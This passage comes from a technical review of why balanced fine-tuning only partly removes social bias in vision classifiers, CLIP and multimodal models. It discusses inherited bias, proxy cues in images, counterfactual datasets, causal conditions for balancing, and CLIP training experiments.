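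This is strong evidence that the fine-tuning data shape a model's final bias, but weaker evidence that they erase inherited bias. At a level of 20%, the network learns to associate eyebags with men from the fine-tuning data. Much of the original gap probably came from this rather than from pretraining, so removing the correlation works partly by preventing bias that fine-tuning would otherwise have added.

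Another of their experiments isolates inherited bias better. They pretrained one network to recognize only one version of a category, such as blond hair, and a second network to recognize only the other, such as brown hair. They then fine-tuned both to recognize the whole category ("light hair"), with equal numbers of positive examples of each version. After fine-tuning on 128 images, a network's AUC on the version it hadn't seen in pretraining was 0.124 lower than the other network's. With 1,024 balanced images, this inherited gap was only 0.036, but it was still statistically significant. The gap was in recognition skill, however, and a stereotype may behave differently.

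Wang and Russakovsky advise choosing fine-tuning data carefully, "at times even over-correcting for a particular bias", which is similar to Cheng and colleagues' idea of adding alkali to acidic water. But the eyebags result didn't require data that reversed the stereotype, since at 40% the people with eyebags were still mostly men. Runs with only 128 images needed larger changes. Direct fine-tuning in the preprint always uses balanced data, while Wang and Russakovsky tried eleven correlation levels from 0 to 100% and looked for one that worked.

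### Frozen layers as an explanation

Wang and Russakovsky think Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze most of the network's layers. This explanation fits the yellow-square experiment, where debiased data worked once every layer could change, but not the CelebA experiment. Salman and colleagues report in their appendix that the link between gender and age in that experiment survived even when they retrained the whole network on balanced data.

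Freezing layers doesn't always preserve bias. Wang and Russakovsky cite research in which retraining only the last layer made networks rely less on misleading correlations. That research used the full CelebA training set of about 130,000 images, far more than the 1,024 that Wang and Russakovsky used in most of their CelebA experiments.

The studies also differ in whether the network had to learn a new task, which may matter more. In the CelebA experiment, the source and target tasks were the same, so the network had already learned features that separated many old faces from young ones. Images that a model already classifies confidently produce little gradient, as in the toy model of nurses and doctors, so a bias that causes few errors can persist for a long time. Wang and Russakovsky's gender-trained network had to learn a new task, so training had more errors to correct. An MLLM that can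 already recognize a nurse is closer to the CelebA case. Neither study tested this explanation.

The two results are also more compatible than their titles suggest. Salman and colleagues compared networks from biased and unbiased sources, so they counted any remaining difference as persistence. Wang and Russakovsky looked for a dataset that greatly reduced bias while preserving performance. Fine-tuning could easily achieve that reduction and still leave some measurable bias.

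### Where the bias sits in a multimodal model

Both studies used classifiers with no language model. In an MLLM, bias could persist because it is in a component that fine-tuning doesn't change. Researchers have tried to locate the bias, and their findings vary with the model and the test.

Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *Images Speak Louder than Words* that images contributed more than text to gender bias in GLIP, a model that finds objects in a picture from a written list of categories. For each object, they took the difference between how often GLIP wrongly reported it in pictures of men and in pictures of women, then added up these differences. The total was 1.43 on MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Masking the people in the images reduced it by 33%, and replacing "man" and "woman" in the text with "person" reduced it by 15%. On a second dataset, the reductions were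 13% and 6%.

The comparison isn't quite even, because masking a person hides clothes and posture as well as gender, while the text was only a list of categories with little gender information to remove. Some of the total was noise, since splitting pictures of men into two random halves gave a score of 0.28. GLIP doesn't generate answers with a large language model, so the result may not apply to LLaVA.

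Fine-tuning one component at a time is a more direct test. In *Freeze and Reveal*, Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP on celebrity portraits that went against gender stereotypes, such as those about beards and smiling. They then tested how accurately it identified the gender of people at work. In scenes with two people, the accuracy gap between men and women was 0.30 before training. It fell to 0.17 when they trained only the text encoder, 0.08 with only the vision encoder and 0.07 with both. They concluded that CLIP's vision encoder is more biased than its text encoder. In PaliGemma 2, which generates text and is therefore closer to LLaVA, they found more bias on the text side.

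The component that is best at fixing a bias may not be its source. In Cheng and colleagues' component tests on LLaVA-7B, the improvements from training the language and visual components separately add up to well over 100% of the improvement from training everything, so these improvements don't measure each component's share of the bias.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, examined the layers of LLaVA and several other models without retraining them. They asked questions such as "Is there a female guard in the photo?", swapped the gender word, and then moved one layer's internal values partway back to what they had been for the original question. They judged a layer more sensitive the more this changed the model's tendency to answer "yes". In LLaVA-1.5-7B, on one set of photographs, the last language layer accounted for 65% of the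 total effect of the swap, and each vision layer they listed accounted for about 34%.

The figures for the vision layers are puzzling. LLaVA's vision encoder processes the picture separately from the question, so changing a word in the question shouldn't alter the encoder's internal values, and restoring them should have no effect. The vision layers of InstructBLIP, another model in the study, did score almost exactly zero. The test also changes gender only in the text, so it is likely to favour the language layers and provides little evidence of how the models respond to a person's appearance.

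A layer's sensitivity was also a poor guide to whether changing it would reduce bias. Zhao and colleagues scaled down some of the weights in six layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, one layer at a time. Shrinking weights in the second most sensitive layer lowered the bias score, initially 0.326, by only 0.003. Doing the same in the first vision layer, one of the less sensitive, lowered it by 0.183. They caution that the larger drop may simply reflect damage to the model, because a model that processes images poorly may answer "no" to everything.

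Gendered answers can also be changed without changing a model's weights. *ViD* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) attributes gender bias to associations learned from text and adjusts the language model's attention to the image while it answers. With this adjustment, LLaVA's score on MS COCO rose from 0.67 to nearly 1, where 1 is best. But the printed formula gives a point for naming the wrong gender and none for the right one, so either the formula or the reading of the scores must be backwards. In addition, the test measures whether the model names gender correctly, not whether it assigns occupations evenly.

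Outsiders can test commercial models only by comparing their responses to different inputs. *Edu-MMBias* (2026) found that GPT-4o showed negligible bias in educational scenarios when given text descriptions of people, but much more when given images, especially about race, health and socioeconomic status. The paper suggests that images bypass safety training done mainly with text. Rezaei and colleagues also measured a drop in fairness when they replaced text with pictures in open models, and its size depended on the model family, not just the number of parameters. Comparing text with images doesn't show that the vision encoder causes the added bias, because the language model may respond differently to visual information than to words.

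### Tuning all the weights or only some

If several parts of a model can carry bias, training only some weights might leave some of the bias untouched. Evidence from text-only models suggests that the number of trained weights matters less than what the training aims at. To reduce bias about gender identities, *PRIDE* (2025) used LoRA to train the equivalent of less than 0.1% of the parameters of three language models. After one epoch, average bias scores had fallen by nearly 40 points from starting values between 70 and 83. Training ten artificial input tokens instead, with the model unchanged, shifted average scores by at most 9 points.

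LoRA had no such benefit in *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which used it to train models to identify the gender of members of the European Parliament. After training, Llama-3.2-3B's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100, was 75 for men and 20 for women. The paper warns that LoRA may amplify existing imbalances unless the training explicitly addresses them.

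Freezing the vision encoder doesn't seem to preserve every kind of bias either. *Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026) reports that freezing it while training LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, clearly hurt general performance but barely changed the model's tendency to rely on text instead of the image. This tendency could worsen social bias when a picture contradicts a stereotype, though it is not itself a social bias.

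Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2024) provide the most useful comparison for MLLMs in *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*. They fine-tuned five models, either training all the weights in the language model's main layers or using LoRA on the same layers, and kept the vision encoder frozen in both cases. The prompts paired photographs of people with questions about traits, skills and occupations that the pictures gave no evidence for. The training pushed the probabilities of "yes" and "no" towards 0.5 each, so this was not ordinary balanced fine-tuning. They tested the models on traits, skills and occupations that had not appeared in training.

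| Measure (average of five models) | Untuned | LoRA | Full tuning of the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traits with significant gender bias | 86% | 56% | 38% |
| Skills with significant gender bias | 48% | 22% | 18% |
| Occupations with significant gender bias | 56% | 38% | 29% |
| MMBench score | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

Bias fell by a large amount even with the vision encoder frozen, so the language model learned to answer more evenly despite whatever associations the encoder had. Full tuning removed more bias than LoRA but lowered the MMBench score about two and a half times as much. LoRA may therefore leave more bias because it changes the model less, as a lower learning rate would. As with direct fine-tuning and CSD, there is no comparison of full tuning and LoRA at an equal loss of general ability.

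The averages also don't show that one model got worse. Both methods increased bias in LLaVA-1.5-13B, the least biased of the five models before training, and full tuning did so more than LoRA. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may be too aggressive for a model with little bias, whereas the learning-rate explanation assumes that it is not aggressive enough.

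## What a balanced dataset leaves unbalanced

Balanced fine-tuning may also fail because the images differ in ways that equal counts don't control. A dataset can contain equal numbers of male and female nurses, but the women might appear more often beside children or in brighter clothes. Unlabelled features like these that correlate with a social attribute are called proxy cues. If a model relies on them, equal counts won't make it fair, and stronger training on the same images may only teach it the cues more thoroughly.

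### Leakage before and after balancing

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, tested this idea on classifiers that label the objects or actions in a photograph. They measured how well someone who saw only the labels could guess whether the photograph showed a man or a woman. To make the guess they trained a small neural network, which they call an attacker. They tested it on equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be right half the time. This gave them three measures:

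- Dataset leakage is the attacker's accuracy when it sees the correct labels.
- Model leakage is its accuracy when it sees a model's predictions.
- Amplification is the amount by which model leakage exceeds the leakage of equally inaccurate labels.

In symbols, for a model with accuracy *a*,

$$\Delta = \lambda_M(a) - \lambda_D(a)$$

where $\lambda_M(a)$ is the model leakage and $\lambda_D(a)$ is the dataset leakage after randomly flipping correct labels until they are only as accurate as the model. Without this adjustment, a poor model could look fair just because its mistakes hide gender. Amplification is zero if the mistakes have nothing to do with gender.

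One of their datasets, imSitu, labels each photograph with a verb such as "cooking". They balanced it by discarding photographs of whichever gender was more common for each verb. They did much the same for the objects in COCO, although photographs with several objects can't be balanced exactly.

| Dataset | Training images | Dataset leakage | Model leakage | Amplification (points) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
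| imSitu, original | 24,301 | 68.3% | 76.9% | 20.5 | 40.1 |
| imSitu, balanced | 14,684 | 54.0% | 74.8% | 21.6 | 33.9 |
| COCO, original | 22,826 | 67.7% | 70.5% | 9.9 | 53.8 |
| COCO, balanced | 6,156 | 53.2% | 63.2% | 10.4 | 42.9 |

On imSitu, balancing brought dataset leakage most of the way down to 50% but lowered model leakage by only two points. Model leakage fell further on COCO, but so did the model's accuracy, and amplification stayed about the same.

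These figures may overstate the problem. The attacker received the model's raw scores for every label, but only yes-or-no labels from the dataset. A model might score "cooking" slightly higher for women without changing its answer, and that would still count as leakage. Balancing the labels wouldn't necessarily remove such small differences, which could partly explain why balancing had so little effect.

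It is also unclear which test images the leakage tests used. Wang and colleagues write that they evaluated every model on the original test set, which isn't balanced. If the leakage tests used it too, amplification on imSitu after balancing should be about 19 or 20 points instead of 21.6. This is still close to the value before balancing, so the main finding would hold.

Unlabelled features are the suspected cause of the bias that remains after balancing. Suppose children appear more often in cooking photographs than in others, and more often with women than with men. If the children aren't labelled, the dataset can't be balanced for them, and a model that learns to associate children with cooking will predict "cooking" too often for women.

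Suppose, for example, that a hypothetical dataset has 100 photographs each of women cooking, men cooking, women doing something else and men doing something else. Children appear in 60 of the photographs of women cooking, 20 of men cooking, 30 of women doing something else and 10 of men doing something else. The person is therefore cooking in 67% of the photographs with children and 43% of those without. A model that relied only on whether a child was present would give women an average cooking probability of 54% and men 46%, although half of each group is cooking. A real model would also use other cues, such as a stove, so it would rely less on the children.

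The loss weights in Cheng and colleagues' method, CSD, would barely help in this example. Their formula, applied to the model's average predictions, gives more weight to men who are cooking and women who aren't. The gap narrows only from 7.1 to 6.4 points because the weights depend on gender and label, while the model's prediction depends on the child.

Hiding parts of the photographs gave more direct evidence that gender information comes from the scene as well as the person. When Wang and colleagues blacked out faces in the original imSitu dataset, model leakage fell only from 76.9% to 75.7%. Blacking out a rectangle around the whole person lowered it to 63.1%, still ten points above the leakage expected from equally inaccurate labels, although the F1 score also dropped to 22.8.

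Wang and colleagues reduced leakage further by changing the training method. They added a second network, a critic, trained to predict gender from the classifier's internal features, and trained the classifier to do its task while making the critic fail. On the original imSitu, this lowered model leakage to 62.7% and reduced F1 by only about two points. Combining the critic with balanced data lowered leakage to 57.5%, the best result on that dataset, so balancing did help once the critic suppressed the proxy cues.

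### Proxy cues in ordinary photographs

Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, looked for the cues themselves. They trained classifiers to tell photographs of men from photographs of women while removing more and more of the image. These are the AUC scores on COCO, where 0.5 is chance:

| What the classifier could see | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 0.93 |
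| The person without the background | 0.93 |
| The person's silhouette | 0.75 |
| The background, with a rectangle hiding the person | 0.71 |
| The positions of 17 points on the body | 0.65 |
| The average amounts of red, green and blue | 0.58 |

Even the average colour of an image, expressed as three numbers, was enough to predict gender better than chance, probably because many of the men were on grassy sports fields, while photographs of women were more often close-ups. On OpenImages, another large collection, the AUC was 0.63 with the person hidden and 0.59 from average colour.

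Both collections contain more men than women, but Meister and colleagues found similar results when they repeated the hiding experiments on balanced versions. Photographs of men and women therefore still differ when there are equal numbers of each. The researchers conclude that removing every gender cue is largely infeasible, partly because a model may need the same features to recognize objects. They don't claim that every cue leads to unfair predictions, since a model may not use it.

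Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, tested whether MLLMs use these cues. They asked models questions such as "Is this person selfish?" about photographs from four widely used gender-bias benchmarks, and measured the gap between men and women in how often the models answered "yes". They then altered one feature of the photographs and measured the gap again.

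One of the models was LLaVA-1.5-7B, which Cheng and colleagues also used. On the three benchmarks with results for this model, masking 10% of the objects changed its gap by 13 to 19% of the original value, and masking 30% changed it by 32 to 55%. Changing the brightness changed the gap by about 3% at most. These results are what one would expect if the model uses proxy cues, because lighting differs little between photographs of men and women in these benchmarks. The comparison is imperfect because the black boxes used for masking distort a picture more than a change in brightness does.

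Some changes were much larger. Slightly blurring the background changed the gap for LLaVA-OneVision, a newer model, by 166% on one benchmark. Percentages like this can be misleading when the original gap is small, and they don't show whether the gap grew or shrank. But masking objects also changed the rankings on one benchmark, moving Qwen2-VL from the least biased model to the second most biased. Some of what these benchmarks measure as gender bias is therefore a response to the surroundings.

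### Swapping the person and keeping the scene

Discarding or repeating photographs can balance only what someone has labelled. It also tends to leave combinations of objects unbalanced. A dataset might show men and women equally often with dogs, with pizza and with couches, yet show mostly men with all three. The COCO experiments in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* (Hirota, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) covered 51 objects, which could appear in more than two quadrillion combinations.

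To fix this, they kept the scene and replaced the person. They erased the largest person from each training photograph and had a diffusion model fill the gap with a man in one version and a woman in another, making 30 attempts at each. For each version, they kept the attempt that best matched the text prompt, left the objects unchanged and stayed closest to the original colours. They checked colour because image generators tend to put women in brighter clothing.

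They measured leakage in much the same way as Wang and colleagues. They also hid the people in test photographs, had the model guess their gender, and divided the more common guess by the less common one. A ratio of 1 means that the scene didn't push the model towards either gender. All the test photographs were real. These are the results for one network, with mean average precision (mAP) as the measure of accuracy:

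| Training data | mAP | Ratio | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 66.4 | 6.3 | 13.4 |
| Balanced by repeating images | 62.6 | 3.8 | 9.7 |
| Balanced by discarding images | 58.3 | 2.0 | 12.2 |
| Originals plus swapped versions | 66.9 | 4.6 | 8.1 |
| Swapped versions only | 66.0 | 1.1 | 7.5 |

Training only on swapped images gave a better ratio and lower leakage than either form of balancing, with almost no loss of accuracy. Adding them to the original photographs worked less well. This is probably because COCO has about twice as many men as women, so most of the painted people in the mixed dataset were women, and signs of artificial painting became a cue for gender.

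Hirota and colleagues also gave some training examples more weight in the loss. That lowered leakage to 8.3 but raised the ratio from 6.3 to 9.1, so the model relied more on the scene when guessing gender. The swapped images also helped BLIP-2, which is closer to LLaVA because it writes captions with a language model. Its ratio fell from 5.7 to 1.2 with the swapped images, and to 3.8 when they balanced the data by repeating images.

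Counterfactual images can remove much of what ordinary balancing misses, but only if the scene stays the same for everyone depicted. Even in this experiment, some leakage remained.

### How closely CMSC controls its images

In the supplement to their ICCV paper, Cheng and colleagues argue that biases in Stable Diffusion XL, which they used to generate their dataset CMSC, don't affect their results. They accept that the model may associate boxing gloves with "belligerent", but consider this outside the scope of their study because the images for a concept differ in race, age and gender while "all other elements remain identical".

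Cheng and colleagues kept the scene fixed only when they changed race. They generated men and women, and young and old people, in separate runs. The argument would work if the scene stayed fixed across every group, because boxing gloves that appear equally often with every group don't reveal anyone's group. But if Stable Diffusion gave gloves to belligerent men more often than to belligerent women, the gloves would become a proxy cue for gender, even though both runs used the same prompt.

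Their filters don't seem designed to catch this, because neither the automatic check against the prompt nor the vote by three people compares the clothes or objects given to different groups. Cheng and colleagues' automatic check uses CLIP, which could even make the imbalance worse. If CLIP associates belligerence with men, a picture of a belligerent woman would need a more obvious scowl to pass, and the women left in the dataset would look angrier than the men. Nobody appears to have checked whether this happened.

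The image prompts create proxy cues for age, because each of the three school levels has one prompt for young people and a different one for old people. In the 2024 preprint, the "university" prompt for a young person describes someone sitting on a campus lawn with a laptop and books. The "university" prompt for an old person reuses the wording of the "middle school" one, including the worn-out clothes and calloused hands, so no model could reliably tell old people under the two labels apart.

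Two other prompts in the preprint have a more visible mistake. The prompts for old people under "middle school" and "high school" specify a White male where race and gender should vary. If they were used as printed, every old person in these two concepts would be a White man. Cheng and colleagues more likely pasted in an example with the blanks already filled, since both prompts continue with "in his or her 60s" and the preprint reports balanced numbers for age and gender.

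The ICCV supplement prints revised prompts that vary race and gender throughout. For old people, the "middle school" prompt now suggests skilled trades, digital skills or community leadership. The "university" prompt no longer mentions middle school, but it doesn't mention university either, and it still specifies deep wrinkles, worn-out clothing and calloused hands. An old graduate may therefore look less educated than an old person who finished only middle school. Young and old people can appear equally often under "university" and still look so different that clothing alone reveals their age.

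Six prompts in the preprint also use "his" or "him" whatever the person's gender: those for tool user, career, family, chef working, earning money and science. Four of them still do in the published version. This could make some women look more masculine or add a man to the scene, but the effect is probably smaller than that of the age prompts.

Meister and colleagues' method offers a simple check, in which a classifier could try to guess gender from CMSC images with the person hidden. An AUC close to 0.5 would support the claim that everything else is the same. Cheng and colleagues don't report such a test. They do report that CMSC resembles real photographs somewhat more closely than SocialCounterfactuals does, with a Fréchet Inception Distance of 24.4 against 27.2. This distance measures how far generated images differ from real ones overall, so it doesn't show whether men and women appear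 in similar scenes.

### Stereotypes in newer synthetic images

Newer synthetic datasets have similar problems. In *Melange*, Rezaei and colleagues used the image generator Flux to draw characters of different religions, although most people's religion isn't visible. Models asked to identify the characters' religion from the pictures scored 0.85 out of 1, so Flux must have added recognizable religious markers. The researchers acknowledge that their religion questions partly test how models respond to those markers. They also didn't control facial expressions or clothing colour, and cite earlier work in which MLLMs associated bright clothes with positive traits. *StylisticBias* (2026) attributes most social bias in MLLMs to a few human visual cues.

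In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) started from 48 photographs of people in six occupations to avoid using fully synthetic images. They had an image-editing model change the face, and the hair where necessary, while keeping the clothes, pose and background the same. This produced ten versions of each photograph, one for each combination of five races and two genders. They then showed models two versions of the same photograph and asked which person earned more, was more educated or would be more comfortable to approach.

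The five models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, still treated the groups differently. They tended to pick men as the higher earners and women as more comfortable to approach. In the income comparisons, several models often picked people from nearly every other group over Black women. The researchers asked each question twice, with the order of the pictures reversed, and discarded 19% of the comparisons, mostly because a model refused to answer.

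Proxy cues outside the face therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least for models not fine-tuned to reduce bias. Results on FairFace also suggest this. Its photographs show mainly faces, with little clothing or background, yet LLaVA-7B still had a MinSkew of −1.02 after direct fine-tuning on CMSC. Expression, hair and make-up can still serve as proxy cues in both datasets.

### When balancing is enough

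In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) used causal graphs (diagrams with arrows from causes to effects) to work out when balancing should succeed. In their framework, some features of an image depend only on the label, some only on the attribute, and some on both. In a picture of a nurse, the uniform might depend only on the occupation and a beard only on gender.

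In the simplest graph, the label and the attribute are correlated only because of some hidden common cause, and no feature depends on both. Balancing then works. More generally, two conditions on the balanced data are sufficient:

- Once a model knows the features that depend only on the label, nothing else in the image helps it predict the label.
- Among images with the same label, those features are unrelated to the attribute.

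Under these conditions, the best possible predictor ignores the attribute, and its accuracy stays the same when the correlation between the attribute and the label changes. The children in the cooking scenes violate the first condition if their presence gives a model evidence of cooking that the stove does not.

Training also has to produce something close to that best predictor. Schrouff and colleagues point out that it may not if the model's internal features mix label and attribute. An MLLM that has learned to represent "nurse" and "woman" together could therefore stay biased even after training on ideal data, which links the explanation based on proxy cues to the one based on inherited bias.

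They tested the theory on handwritten digits. The task was to tell small digits from large ones, and the images had a strip of red or blue noise at the top as the attribute. In the unbalanced data, the colour usually matched the answer. They then made two harder versions:

- With a second confounder, each image also had a green cross on the left or the right. Its position was correlated with the digit, and the researchers balanced only the colour.
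- With entangled features, the strip was blue if the digit belonged to one class, if the attribute had one of its two values, or both. The colour therefore still gave information about the digit after balancing. Red appeared with only one class of digit, and with equal numbers of every combination, blue would go with the other class two times out of three.

They tested every model on images without the misleading correlation:

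| Training data | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple case, unbalanced | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Simple case, balanced | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Second confounder, balanced | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Entangled features, balanced | 0.67 | 0.00 |

Balancing nearly solved the simple case. With entangled features, the model trained on balanced data got almost every image in one group wrong. The table has no results from unbalanced data for the two harder versions, so it shows that balancing wasn't enough, but not whether it made a difference.

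The right additional remedy also depended on the graph. Schrouff and colleagues tried penalizing the model when its outputs for examples with the same label differed between groups. The penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy when features were entangled, but lowered it to chance when there was a second confounder, probably because the model came to rely entirely on the green cross.

Their experiment on real photographs fell between these extremes. The task was to detect blond hair in pictures of celebrities, where few men are blond. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 0.31 to 0.67 and overall accuracy from 0.79 to 0.84. Starting from a pretrained network raised worst-group accuracy to 0.73, still well below the overall 0.87. They suspect another confounder caused the remaining gap, though they didn't identify one. Balancing therefore removed much of the problem even though the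 conditions probably didn't hold.

### Which case social concepts resemble

Concepts with distinctive objects, such as "chef working" and "tool user", are closest to the simple case. A hammer looks the same whoever holds it, so balanced images should remove the bias if the rest of the scene is also the same for everyone. In ordinary photographs, or in CMSC if its men and women differ in other ways, these concepts are closer to the case with a second confounder.

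Personality concepts are more like the entangled case. A smile helps show that someone is pleasant, but if women smile more in photographs, a smile also indicates gender. The school levels for old people in CMSC are entangled by design, because the prompts use a worn face and rough hands to show both age and lack of education.

Personality labels also depend partly on the observer. People may call someone "pleasant" because of how that person looks, in which case appearance causes the label. Schrouff and colleagues tested this causal direction with Amazon reviews, whose text influences whether readers find them helpful. Balancing the helpfulness ratings against an artificial attribute raised worst-group accuracy from 0.09 to 0.40, but accuracy on the training distribution was 0.57, compared with 0.66 when they balanced only the ratings. If social labels work the same way, a balanced dataset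 may make a model fairer but also make it discard useful information.

If this classification is right, balanced fine-tuning should help most with responsibility concepts, which usually involve visible objects or settings, and least with personality. The ICCV supplement allows a rough test. These are the reductions in MaxSkew when Cheng and colleagues directly fine-tuned and tested each model on the same group of concepts:

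| Model | Personality | Responsibility | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 33% | 35% | 39% |
| LLaVA-13B | 18% | 34% | 20% |
| Qwen-VL | 51% | 95% | 2% |
| Bunny | 22% | less than 1% | 14% |

LLaVA-13B and Qwen-VL improved most on responsibility, as expected, but Bunny hardly improved on it. The two LLaVA models were the only ones that improved less on personality than on anything else. Several starting scores are also higher than the formula for Skew should allow, so these numbers neither confirm nor refute the classification.

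Proxy cues also can't explain why CSD did better than direct fine-tuning, because both methods used the same images. They may help explain the bias that remained after both. CSD keeps adjusting its sampling during training. Schrouff and colleagues expect methods that do this to run into the same problems as ordinary balancing once the adjustments settle, although they think the changing mix of images might help early on. CSD can make a model pay more attention to male nurses, but if the male nurses in the dataset look different from the female ones in some unlabelled way, the model can still learn to tell the two groups apart by that difference.

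## Balanced data in CLIP: group shares change fast, associations slowly

A model may also stay biased after balanced fine-tuning because some kinds of bias take much longer to unlearn than others. For *CLIP the Bias* (2024), Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained more than 150 CLIP models on web images, using balanced data for all, part or none of the training. A short period of balanced training corrected the models' overall preference for one gender but did much less to weaken their associations between gender and occupation.

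### How CLIP differs from an MLLM

CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector. During training, the model processes captioned images in batches (of 16,384 in this study) and learns to make each image's vector more similar to its own caption's vector than to the other captions' vectors. The loss averages this task with the reverse task of matching captions to images (Girrbach et al.). If captions about nurses mostly accompany pictures of women, the vector for "nurse" ends up close to the vectors for pictures of women.

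A trained CLIP model classifies a picture by comparing it with a list of captions. If the image has the vector $z^v$ and the captions have the vectors $z^t_1$ to $z^t_n$, the probability of caption *k* is

$$p_k = \frac{\exp\left(\langle z^v, z^t_k\rangle / T\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\left(\langle z^v, z^t_j\rangle / T\right)}$$

where the angle brackets denote the dot product and *T* is a learned number that controls how strongly the model favours the best match.

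CLIP can only score captions it is given, whereas an MLLM writes its own answer. LLaVA uses only CLIP's image encoder and passes the output to a language model that has its own associations. The CLIP models in the study were also small, with 30 or 100 million parameters per encoder, compared with at least seven billion in the LLaVA models.

### Representation bias and association bias

Representation bias means favouring one group overall when the image gives no evidence about group. For a model *f* that divides its probability among the groups, it is

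$$\max_k \left|\pi_k - \mathbb{E}[f_k(x)]\right|$$

where $\pi_k$ is the target share for group *k* and $\mathbb{E}[f_k(x)]$ is the average probability the model gives that group. Suppose a model has to choose between "man" and "woman" for pictures of cars, dogs and furniture. An indifferent model would give each an average probability of 0.5. If "man" averages 0.8, the representation bias is 0.3.

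Association bias means linking a group to a label:

$$\max_{k,r} \left|\mathbb{E}[f_r(x) \mid s_k = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f_r(x) \mid s_k = 0]\right|$$

Here $f_r(x)$ is the probability of label *r*, and $s_k$ is 1 if the person belongs to group *k* and 0 otherwise. If a model labels 280 of 1,000 women and 120 of 1,000 men as nurses, the difference for "nurse" is 0.28 − 0.12 = 0.16. The association bias is the largest such difference over all labels.

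Skew also measures association, but as a ratio. In this example it is 0.34 for women and −0.51 for men. If the model used the label a tenth as often, for 28 women and 12 men, Skew would stay the same but the difference would shrink to 0.016. Association bias therefore gives little weight to stereotypes about labels that a model rarely uses.

### The training experiments

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues took their data from WebLI, Google's collection of captioned web images. They detected gender and occupation in the images with a classifier and in the captions with a text search. They then discarded about 10% of the image-caption pairs to equalize the numbers of men and women and remove the correlation between gender and occupation.

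Their algorithm gives each pair a weight *q* between 0 and 1, which determines how likely the pair is to stay in the dataset. It looks for weights that satisfy two conditions:

$$\left|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)]\right| \le \epsilon_R \qquad \left|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)\,y_r]\right| \le \epsilon_D$$

where $y_r$ is 1 if label *r* applies and the two ε are small tolerances. The condition on the left sets the group shares, and together with it the one on the right removes the correlation between group and label.

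They kept the labels from images and captions separate because merging them can hide a correlation. In their example of eight made-up image-caption pairs, gender and occupation are uncorrelated if a label counts whenever either the image or the caption shows it. But the correlation is 0.58 in the images alone and −0.60 in the captions alone, so both encoders would still learn from biased data.

A second version of the dataset also removed correlations between gender and about 40 proxy cues that a language model had suggested, such as "briefcase", "helmet" and "sewing". The paper gives the example of a pilot's cockpit, which looks like machinery. Even if gender and "pilot" are uncorrelated in the data, machinery may appear more often with men elsewhere.

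Each model in the main experiment started from random parameters and saw one billion pairs. To find out how quickly biases form and fade, the researchers switched datasets partway through. The first stage lasted 0, 10 or 90% of training, and either the original or the balanced data came first. They ran each setup with three random seeds and also varied model size and vector length.

### What changed quickly and what changed slowly

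The researchers measured representation bias on about 8,000 random ImageNet photographs. Balancing the training data reduced this bias, but training on more of the original data did not. The last dataset a model saw had a strong influence, even when it made up only 10% of the training. Ending with balanced data countered bias the model had picked up earlier, while ending with original data brought bias back after a long balanced stage.

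Association bias was measured by comparing the probabilities of occupations for men and women in two collections of faces, FairFace and UTKFace, and in MIAP, a collection of more varied scenes. Longer training on the original data made this bias worse. Balanced data reduced it gradually, and the reduction depended on how much of the training used balanced data. Whether the balanced data came first or last made little difference.

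The paper shows these results only as curves, but it gives exact figures for a larger experiment with SigLIP, a variant of CLIP that judges whether each image and caption in a batch match. The researchers trained one SigLIP model on ten billion pairs of original data and another on ten billion pairs balanced for gender, occupation and proxy cues. They then showed each model a random picture of a man and one of a woman and asked which person was, for example, the nurse. These are the differences, in percentage points, between how often a model picked the man and the woman, for the occupation where the difference was largest:

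| Test images | Original data | Balanced data | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 | 23% |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 | 12% |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 | 28% |

On FairFace, the model trained on the original data picked one gender about 69% of the time for its most biased occupation, compared with about 65% for the model trained on balanced data. Most of the bias by this measure therefore remained. The second model had never seen unbalanced data, so too little training on balanced data can't fully explain the remaining bias. But the table covers only the most biased occupation and has no error bars, and balancing the proxy cues may have made the result worse, as it did in the main experiment.

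One reason for the difference in speed may be the number of relevant examples. Suppose a model's preference for "man" over "woman" in a picture of someone with occupation *o* is

$$c + d_o$$

where *c* is a general preference and $d_o$ is specific to the occupation. Every picture of a person affects *c*, but only pictures of nurses affect the term for nurses. If 1% of the people in the data are nurses, that term gets about a hundredth as much training as *c*. The last tenth of a long training run could then be enough to correct *c* while barely changing the term for nurses. A real CLIP model doesn't separate the two so neatly, and the experiments didn't test this explanation.

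### Why balancing proxy cues had mixed effects

Balancing the proxy cues as well as gender and occupation reduced representation bias, especially in models with long vectors trained on a lot of data. But it left association bias higher than balancing only gender and occupation did. The researchers suggest that the algorithm may not be able to satisfy all the constraints at once, so adding 40 proxy cues leaves more of the correlation between gender and occupation in the data.

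They also caution in their appendix that balancing an incomplete list of proxy cues may not help, and sometimes strengthens the dependence on gender through the omitted cues. A list suggested by a language model is unlikely to be complete.

### Effects on accuracy

In the main experiment, balancing improved the models' average accuracy at classifying images but made them worse at retrieval (finding the right caption for an image, or the reverse). Both effects were statistically significant (p < 10⁻⁵).

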